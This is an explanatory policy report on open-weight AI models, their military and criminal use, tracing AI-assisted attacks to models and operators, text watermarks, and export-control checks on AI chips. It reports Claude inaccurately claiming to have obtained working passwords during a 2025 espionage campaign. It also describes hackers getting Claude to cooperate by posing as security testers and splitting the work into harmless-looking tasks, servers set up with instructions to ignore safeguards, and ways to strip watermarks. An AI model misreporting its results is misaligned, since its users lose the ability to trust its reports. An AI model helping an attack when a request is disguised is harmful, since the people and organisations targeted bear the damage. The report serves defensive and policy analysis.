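The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters (weights) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Users often compress models to 8 or 4 bits per parameter, which usually reduces quality slightly. A trillion-parameter model takes about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits or 500 at 4 bits. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so it can hold the model at 8 bits with some room left for the text the model is processing.

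| Model size | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold it at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 13 GB | 6.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | A good laptop |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | One eight-chip server |
| 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Two eight-chip servers |

The last row is for a model the size of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Two such servers are expensive for a private person but cheap for an army or a successful criminal group. Each draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which is far too little to stand out on an electricity bill or in a satellite image.

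When someone uses a copy of the model hosted by another company, any record of that use is held by the host, not the original developer. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot, but does not require one for internal use. Moonshot may therefore know who its biggest hosts are, but it has no similar way to learn about a ministry that runs the model for its own staff.

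### How capable are the models that nobody monitors?

Closed models still lead open-weight models by a few months on most measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the true lag could be longer.

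The gap is wider on some other tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the best open-weight model for hacking, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models, but warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. It also found that open-weight models struggled with well-defined office tasks, such as data analysis, that the best closed models did fairly well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) was more positive in August, judging GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind overall, according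 to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

These lags limit how long a provider can use monitoring to keep a new ability under control. Taking over AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A closed model first completed the attack in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July, Kimi K3 had completed it in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

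An attacker with unmonitored weights can retry as often as they like. If one attempt in ten succeeded and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, and early failures on a real network might alert somebody.

Models that fit on a laptop are weaker, but they also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

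Many forbidden uses never needed a leading model. In September 2022, OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, which transcribes speech and translates it into English. An intelligence unit could have run it on a laptop to translate an intercepted phone call, four years before the newest closed models arrived. How far open models lag behind closed ones matters for advanced hacking and perhaps for biology, but hardly at all for this kind of help with targeting.

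### Downloads, traffic and exposed servers

Download sites publish a count for each model, and Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Downloads don't equal users, because a company's automated systems may download the same files every time they start, and a ministry may download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines. The site may record the network address of whoever downloaded the files, but it has no record of what they did with them.

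Services that pass requests on to many models can see more. One of them, OpenRouter, published a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025, covering about 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Open-weight models handled around a third of the traffic by late 2025, and more than half of that was role-play. The study is useful evidence about hobbyists and software developers, but it is unlikely to include a weapons laboratory with its own server, which would have no reason to send its requests through a US company.

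The companies that host open-weight models would not see such a laboratory's requests either, but they could run classifiers on the traffic they do handle. A government could require them to.

Researchers can also find some private servers by scanning the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but the machine's owner can open it to outsiders by changing one setting. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for such servers for 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Only about 23,000 were persistently online, and 36% appeared just once. China had a little over 30% of the total, according to The Hacker News (2026).

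The scans often revealed which models a server had and how its owner had set it up. Nearly half the servers let the model use software tools. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, and the true number could be higher because the scan captured only instructions that appeared in the servers' responses. Most models were compressed, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of the versions found. For up to 19% of the servers, the researchers could not even classify the type of network, let alone identify the owner.

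However, the scan found only servers that their owners had left open, by choice or by mistake. It would miss any server behind a properly configured firewall or on an air-gapped network. It also did not record what people asked the models. Such a scan can give a rough idea of how widely people run models themselves and help warn owners whose machines a stranger could hijack, but it is a poor way to find military users.

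### Llama, DeepSeek and the Chinese military

Outsiders have learned more about military use from documents the users published themselves. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers from three institutions described a model they had named ChatBIT. Two of the institutions are under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Reuters reported on the paper that November, and Dawn republished the article as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024).

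The researchers had further trained Llama 2 13B on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for people planning operations. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions. They did not disclose whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that so little extra data would achieve much. In a separate paper, two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies.

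Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its policy. It could do little else, because a lawsuit would probably have meant asking a Chinese court to enforce an American company's terms against China's own military. Meta also argued that one outdated model was irrelevant compared with the trillion dollars it said China was investing in AI. That may well be right about the military balance, but it does not make Meta's restriction any easier to enforce.

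Chinese developers have since released strong models of their own, which the PLA can use. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle, powered by DeepSeek, that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

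Military use may not have breached DeepSeek's or Alibaba's terms, since the licences of R1 and many Qwen models allow it. Neither company answered Reuters' questions about the military use. The US State Department said DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders alone could not establish that, because a contractor can build on downloaded weights without contacting DeepSeek.

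Such documents are better evidence of interest than of use. A tender describes what a buyer wants, a patent may never become a product, and researchers tend to present their own systems favourably. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed or verify the Xi'an result. Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence because they show that the military chose a supplier. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected AI-related awards by the PLA and found that 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

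A large set of documents can reveal a pattern that no single document would. The Decoder reported that three CSET researchers read thousands of PLA procurement requests from three years and concluded that the military was testing AI for tracking ships, finding targets on land, at sea and in space, and producing deepfake disinformation. But the evidence arrives late and depends on the PLA continuing to publish. Reuters reported on ChatBIT about 16 months after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. The most secret projects presumably never appear in a public tender.

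### Should developers keep releasing the strongest models?

Some argue that publishing a model's weights ends any real control over how people use it, so developers should stop publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told the technology news site The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He also argued that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The argument against release depends largely on its permanence, because a developer that underestimates a model cannot correct the mistake later.

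Supporters of openness point out that the privacy that hides a weapons designer also protects everyone else. For example, a hospital can run a model on patient records without sending them to another company. AISI acknowledges this benefit. It adds that no provider can change or withdraw a model from users who have its weights, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models hacked it in 2026.

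The main factual disagreement is over how much harm current models do. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, and he saw little sign of disaster more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Epoch AI's hacking index puts GLM-5.3 slightly lower, at 160 against 165. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities, nicknamed "Black October", then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous and concedes that "fine" understates the expense and turbulence ahead.

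In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied open weights for President Biden. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's report, compares restricting releases with two alternatives, monitoring the risks and promoting openness. Under the monitoring option, the government would test models, gather information from developers and platforms, and prepare to act if a model became too dangerous. Officials would learn what open models could do in general, but not what any particular person was doing with one. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restricting the weights available at the time.

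After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the report, his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Some of the testing continued, and CAISI has since assessed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It published the Kimi K3 results with AISI on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, but neither government had the power to stop a Chinese company. NTIA had warned that American restrictions would not remove the risk unless other countries with capable developers adopted them too. According to The Next Web, the White House's newer voluntary framework for reviewing models leaves out open ones.

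NTIA mentioned a compromise called staged release, in which a developer first offers a model to a limited group or through an API, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming happens. In the few months before the weights are public, the developer can watch how people misuse the model and defenders can prepare. This helps most when the developer leads the field, because holding back a model achieves much less if a rival has already released one just as capable.

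### Controls at the point of harm

When nobody can monitor the model, society can still try to stop the harmful act. Someone who designs a virus with a downloaded model normally has to order DNA to make it. Many DNA suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer used Claude, Kimi or a textbook.

AI can also weaken such checks. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed their DNA. The software's makers then updated it, and it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening also offers no protection when a supplier doesn't use it, so its supporters want governments to require it.

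In computer security, the equivalent is to fix vulnerabilities and detect intruders quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would protect users whichever model an attacker had. Hospitals and small firms that update slowly would remain exposed. Lambert adds that an attacker who finds such a flaw still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

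Military targeting has no such checkpoint outside the army. A unit that runs an open-weight model on its own server does not need to buy from a DNA supplier or break into anyone's network. Its officers and lawyers can check a target before the strike, but outsiders normally learn of the strike only afterwards, and they can't tell from the damage whether a model helped choose the target.

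## Can an operation that used AI be traced to a model and an operator?

Attribution means using evidence to identify the model, the operator or the state behind an operation. A hacking operation usually leaves more evidence of its methods than an airstrike does, because investigators can examine the hackers' software and the servers they worked from. Even so, investigators may identify only some of those involved. For example, they might find the account that gave a model its instructions without learning who employed the account's user.

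| Question | Main evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operation use AI? | Speed, style of the code, prompts inside malware | People can write in the same style, and attackers can clean up code |
| Which model? | Provider logs, model names in malware, watermarks, writing style | A reseller may secretly substitute another model |
| Which account or person? | Provider logs, access keys, payment details | The attacker may have stolen the account or key |
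| Which state? | Servers, targets, working hours, intercepts, informants | Another group can imitate habits, and contractors have many clients |

Even the attacker may not know which model handled their requests. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. CyberScoop reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek did the reverse, forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. A record of a request to a Chinese model could therefore lead an investigator to the wrong model.

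### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how the hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to carry out most of the operation.

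A human operator chose a target. Software the hackers had built then divided the attack into small tasks for separate instances of Claude, which mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested stolen passwords. Claude also sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an actual attack. Anthropic estimates that each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

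The hackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Each task also looked harmless by itself.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. The estimate seems to leave out building the attack software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people did that part and that it was the hardest, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

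Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress under oath that December how the company had detected the operation. He described its classifiers and its rules that search for known suspicious patterns (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). One of these systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

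Anthropic could tell from its logs that the hackers had used Claude, and which accounts they had used. To identify the state behind them, the company relied on the kind of evidence long used to investigate ordinary hacking, and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, stopped at weekends and appeared to be inactive during a Chinese holiday.

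The working hours are weak evidence by themselves. Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone, and a patient impostor could keep Chinese office hours and holidays. Overlapping infrastructure can be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details.

Security researchers criticised this lack of detail. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or traces of their tools. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations use these indicators to check whether the same hackers attacked them. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing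 the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained its attribution method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the finding.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others it had agreements to share information with. He also said he couldn't reveal all the evidence pointing to China. Private sharing helps defenders, and a recipient who found the indicators unconvincing could say so. But the public cannot tell how thoroughly any recipient checked them.

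Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. She suggested they wanted Washington to notice. Graham thought Claude probably appealed to them because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

### State-linked hacking in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several more hacking operations with links to states, but it is less definite about who was behind them.

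| Operation | What Anthropic reports about the operator | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on Ukrainian and other European targets | A Russian speaker using the handle "JackPoterz" | Consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard |
| Intrusions against about 50 organisations | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of them undergraduates | Some collection matched state priorities; no sponsor named |
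| Profiling Israelis and Jewish organisations, and disguising malware | Worked partly in Persian | "Iran-nexus" |
| Tracking US naval forces and researching weaknesses in ships' systems | The same account developed software for Iranian state systems | "Iran-nexus" |

Anthropic gives no confidence level for any of these links to a state. "Nexus" is a deliberately loose term that can cover an intelligence officer, a contractor or a sympathiser.

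The Russian case has some outside support. The US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers in Anthropic's case compromised at least three companies that run hotel guest WiFi, then sent malware to guests' devices to reach officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft published its own account of this method in July 2026.

The same hackers used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rewrite it until it went undetected. Investigators often connect attacks through reused code, so constant rewriting could make attacks harder to link. Rewriting does less to hide the hackers' consistent interest in Ukrainian drones, which could also help investigators connect attacks.

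The Changsha group shows that a provider can learn a lot about individual operators without identifying their employer. Anthropic knew what two of the operators studied, and that one had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Operators can be easy to identify when they use the same model for hacking and job applications. But Anthropic found that the group had concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. The students might have worked for a state contractor, for themselves or for both.

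Similarly, in the case described earlier of a Chinese actor monitoring dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor and not a state body.

Even the account behind a request is misleading if the access key was stolen. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and related organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys, which mixed the malicious requests with those of the rightful owners. Tracing a malicious request to its key would have identified the theft victim instead of the attacker.

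Investigators once treated a large, skilled campaign as a sign of state backing. Anthropic argues that they no longer can, because this hacktivist, a criminal group and the Russian spies all ran campaigns that would until recently have needed a team of experts. By that reasoning, the scale of the 2025 campaign is also weak evidence of a state sponsor.

### Keys and prompts left in malware

Investigators without access to a provider's logs can sometimes identify a model from the malware itself. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported emails that appeared to come from a ministry official and contained malware it named LAMEHUG. The program collected documents and information about the infected computer. It sent written instructions to a language model and ran the commands the model returned, rather than relying only on built-in commands.

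Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's public service. The malware contained the prompts and the model's name, so anyone with a copy could tell that it used AI and which model it called.

Identifying the operator was harder. Google thinks the hackers probably used stolen access tokens, which would lead to the tokens' rightful owners. The requests also came from infected computers, so Hugging Face's connection records would mainly have helped find victims.

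CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) links the attacks with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google later named APT28 without that qualification, as did MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026). Google may have had further evidence, but readers of only the later accounts would not know that CERT-UA was less certain.

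Researchers can also search for such malware systematically. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. More than 7,000 files contained keys for AI services, with over 6,000 different keys among them. Developers of harmless software also leave keys in their programs by mistake, so the researchers looked for embedded prompts and used small language models to judge whether the intent was malicious. They found MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware to use a language model.

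Google found another program, PromptFlux, by searching VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). The program contained a Gemini access key and used the model to rewrite its own code. Google disabled the assets behind it but did not attribute it to a particular group. Google learned more about an Iranian state-sponsored group, which had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

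PromptLock, a ransomware program, ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:20b locally through Ollama, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The program contained prompts, but no AI company had a log of the requests. The security company ESET announced the discovery in August 2025 without knowing who had written the program. Researchers at New York University then said it was their experiment.

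Hackers can leave even less evidence by keeping both the model and the attack software on their own server and sending only ordinary commands to the victim's computers. The victim would then have no prompts or keys to find. An attack's speed might suggest automation, but not necessarily AI, because hackers have automated attacks with simple scripts for decades. To identify the model, investigators would probably have to seize the server, intercept the hackers' communications or find an informant.

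### Watermarks and writing styles

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text so that software can recognise it later. Researchers at the University of Maryland proposed a simple version in 2023. For each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half.

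To check a passage, someone with the key counts the favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured, and the probability of finding at least 140 by chance is less than one in ten million. If somebody rewrites a marked passage so that only half its words still carry the pattern, the expected count falls to 120. About one ordinary passage in 350 would score at least that high, so a government that flagged every passage scoring 120 or more would get nearly 3,000 false alarms from a million ordinary passages.

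Google uses a more advanced watermark, SynthID, for text from Gemini. Google warns that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce its detector's confidence. In 2025 tests, Xia Han and colleagues also found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, made the watermark much harder to detect. Computer code is hard to watermark because there is often only one correct way to continue a line. Someone who runs an open-weight model also runs the software that chooses each word. That software adds this type of watermark, so they can usually switch it off.

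Models also write in recognisable ways. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. It still worked fairly well after another model had paraphrased or translated the texts, but much less well after the texts had been summarised. The same year, Tamas Bisztray and colleagues identified, with 95.4% accuracy, which of five models had written a C program.

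Both tests gave the classifier a short list of candidate models that always included the right one. Investigators of a real attack would have to consider hundreds of models, including privately modified ones, and people may have edited the code. Some models may also sound like Claude because their developers trained them on Claude's answers. Even with only five candidates, the classifier was wrong almost 5% of the time, which is acceptable for generating a lead but far too high for a public accusation.

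Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case in which Google relied on style to detect AI use. Criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Their script had unusually many explanatory notes, textbook formatting and an invented severity score for the flaw. From these clues, Google concluded with high confidence that they had used an AI model to help find and exploit the flaw. It did not think the model was Gemini and named no other. The clues are persuasive together, but Google gave no error rate for its method, and a more careful criminal could have removed them all. Several influence operators had already asked Claude to remove signs of automated writing from their texts.

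### Airstrikes

After an airstrike, it is often easier to identify the state responsible than to find out whether it used AI. Bomb fragments and flight records can show which air force carried out the strike, but not how it chose the target.

A weapon that carries its own model, like the explosive drones the Russian freelancers were designing, is an exception. If a memory chip survived a crash, investigators might recover the model and the rules it followed. They could not do this with a bomb whose target came from software on a server hundreds of kilometres away.

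People sometimes infer the use of AI from how quickly an army finds targets. Speed was good evidence in the 2025 espionage case, because no human hacker could match Claude's bursts of several requests per second. It is much weaker evidence of AI use in targeting, because an army that attacks 100 sites a day may have hired more analysts or drawn up the list before the war. To establish whether an army used AI, investigators need the target files, the system's logs or somebody who worked with the system, like the Israeli intelligence officer who spoke to the Associated Press.

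A state is responsible for its army's strikes whatever software the army used, so courts can often judge whether an attack was lawful without identifying a model. But enforcing a ban on using AI to select targets would require more evidence.

### What could a state prove in public?

A government can publish malware, server addresses and other indicators that outside experts can examine. Murray cites the detailed indicators that CISA and cyber agencies in other countries released for a Chinese state espionage campaign. With malware like LAMEHUG, such a release could also prove which model the program called. Proving who gave the orders is harder, because that evidence often comes from informants or intercepted communications, which governments rarely want to reveal.

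When the best evidence is in an AI company's logs, even the company's own government may repeat its account in public without showing that anyone has checked it. US senators Hassan and Ernst relied on Anthropic's report for the basic facts when they wrote to the National Cyber Director about the 2025 campaign. Graham testified under oath, which gave the company a strong reason to be truthful, but his testimony did not include the logs. He also used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, which Anthropic already supported.

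Even an honest company can get the details of an operation wrong. Anthropic originally said in its announcement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders might have found the first figure implausible, but they couldn't have worked out the right one without the logs.

An independent examiner could compare a provider's logs with records from the victims. If Claude scanned a company's server at a particular time, the server's log should show a connection at that time. The examiner could confirm the match without publishing prompts or secret details about the victim's network. A match would be strong evidence that particular Claude accounts were used to carry out the attack, though not that China had ordered it.

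Outside groups can sometimes help identify the people behind an account. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks the Russian mercenary group. Their reporting also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved, which made the public case stronger than one based on Anthropic's logs alone.

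## What do export-control end-use checks show about checking AI use?

Attribution starts after an operation has happened. Governments that export sensitive goods have long tried to find misuse earlier through end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer's premises to see whether the buyer still has the goods and uses them as declared. The United States has checked machine tools and aircraft parts this way for decades, and AI chips now fall under the same system.

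### From licence to visit

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security and names the buyer and the intended use. The buyer may have to sign an end-user statement, in which it describes the use and promises not to pass the goods on without permission. For many licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce issues this statement. The Bureau can order a pre-licence check to find out whether the buyer is genuine and, later, a post-shipment verification.

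Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to decide which checks to make. An export control officer, usually posted at an embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects documents. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes three ratings. A check is rated favourable if the buyer is complying fully, unfavourable if there are signs of a breach, and unverified if the officer could not complete it, for example because nobody would open the door.

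After an unfavourable check, the Bureau should put the buyer on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead. After an unverified one, it can also add the buyer to the public Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that buyer, and need a signed statement from it even to ship goods that require no licence. The Entity List is harsher, because exporters need a licence to supply a company on it and the Bureau often refuses. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* points out that a failed check also makes it harder for the exporter to ship, which gives sellers a reason to prefer customers who will accept a visit.

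The State Department runs a similar programme, Blue Lantern, for arms that companies sell abroad. It uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help pick many of its cases.

### What the checks find

The latest Commerce totals come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. The Blue Lantern figures come from *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the State Department's report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

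| | Commerce Department | Blue Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in fiscal year 2025 | 1,840 completed | More than 390 begun |
| Countries | 73 | 82 |
| Timing | 54 before the licence, 1,786 after shipment | Before the licence, before shipment and after shipment |
| Poor results | About 20% of Russia-related checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | 27% of the more than 350 cases closed in 2025 |

In many of the checks with poor results, officials learned very little. Of the 676 Russia-related checks, 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified. In Blue Lantern, the most common reason for an unfavourable finding was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. Both departments look for suspicious transactions when choosing what to check, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate how many exports are diverted.

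The Bureau had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2022 and 2023, in ten locations, though Congress has since paid for more. The inspector general found that the specialists who handle the results did not always act on an officer's findings, and that their supervisors did not consistently check their work. Of the 94 unverified cases, the Bureau never added 15 to the watch list and added 19 only after the auditors asked. It took 706 days to add one company.

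A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. The Bureau selected 642 shipments for post-shipment checks in five years, or about one in every 14,600 exports. It left 99 of these checks open for months or years, and 23 of them had never taken place, which managers learned from the auditors.

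The Bureau objected to the Russia audit on the grounds that most American exports are outside its authority or, like farm goods, pose little risk. That is a fair criticism of the ratio, but it does not explain the 23 missing visits. The State Department has had similar trouble with arms the US government itself supplies. GAO found in 2025 that State had reported three end-use violations to Congress since 2019, but State could not show that it had assessed whether most known incidents met the legal criteria for reporting. An AI company with complete usage logs could fail in the same way if its staff did not follow up on alerts.

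### Visits in China

Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, the United States must ask the Chinese Ministry of Commerce to arrange any visit to a Chinese factory. The company therefore knows that an inspector is coming, and the ministry can prevent a check by postponing it rather than refusing. By 2022 visits on the mainland had largely stalled, partly because of the pandemic.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau set time limits on this delay. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days after the request, the Bureau would start adding the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it would start moving the company to the Entity List. It put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day. In December it removed 25 Chinese companies from that list because the ministry had let officers visit them.

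The policy began a week into fiscal year 2023, so the inspector general's annual figures give a convenient before and after:

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment checks selected in China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, which must account for some of the rise. But the quick December visits suggest that the threat worked. Chinese companies wanted American goods, and the threat gave them a reason to press their own ministry to schedule visits. It had much less effect in Russia, which had already lost access to most of these goods. In December 2022 the Bureau moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because their government had not allowed the checks.

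### Smuggled chips

AI chips are small, expensive and easy to resell, and large numbers have gone missing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In the largest criminal case, a March 2026 indictment accuses three people, including a co-founder of the American company Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

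Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars of AI chips. Because it was a Singaporean company on paper, its suppliers needed no licence, and officials had no application to examine. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* criticises Huang for not telling senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. Investigators have not yet established how many of the chips went on to China or what Nvidia knew.

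In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The November 2026 rule that restricts renting chips remotely also closes part of the gap that Megaspeed used. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient qualifies as American-owned. The Bureau can therefore examine buyers in those countries before the chips ship.

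### Where is the chip now?

US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to an August 2025 Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging is useful only until somebody unpacks the server. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a more lasting way to verify where exported chips are.

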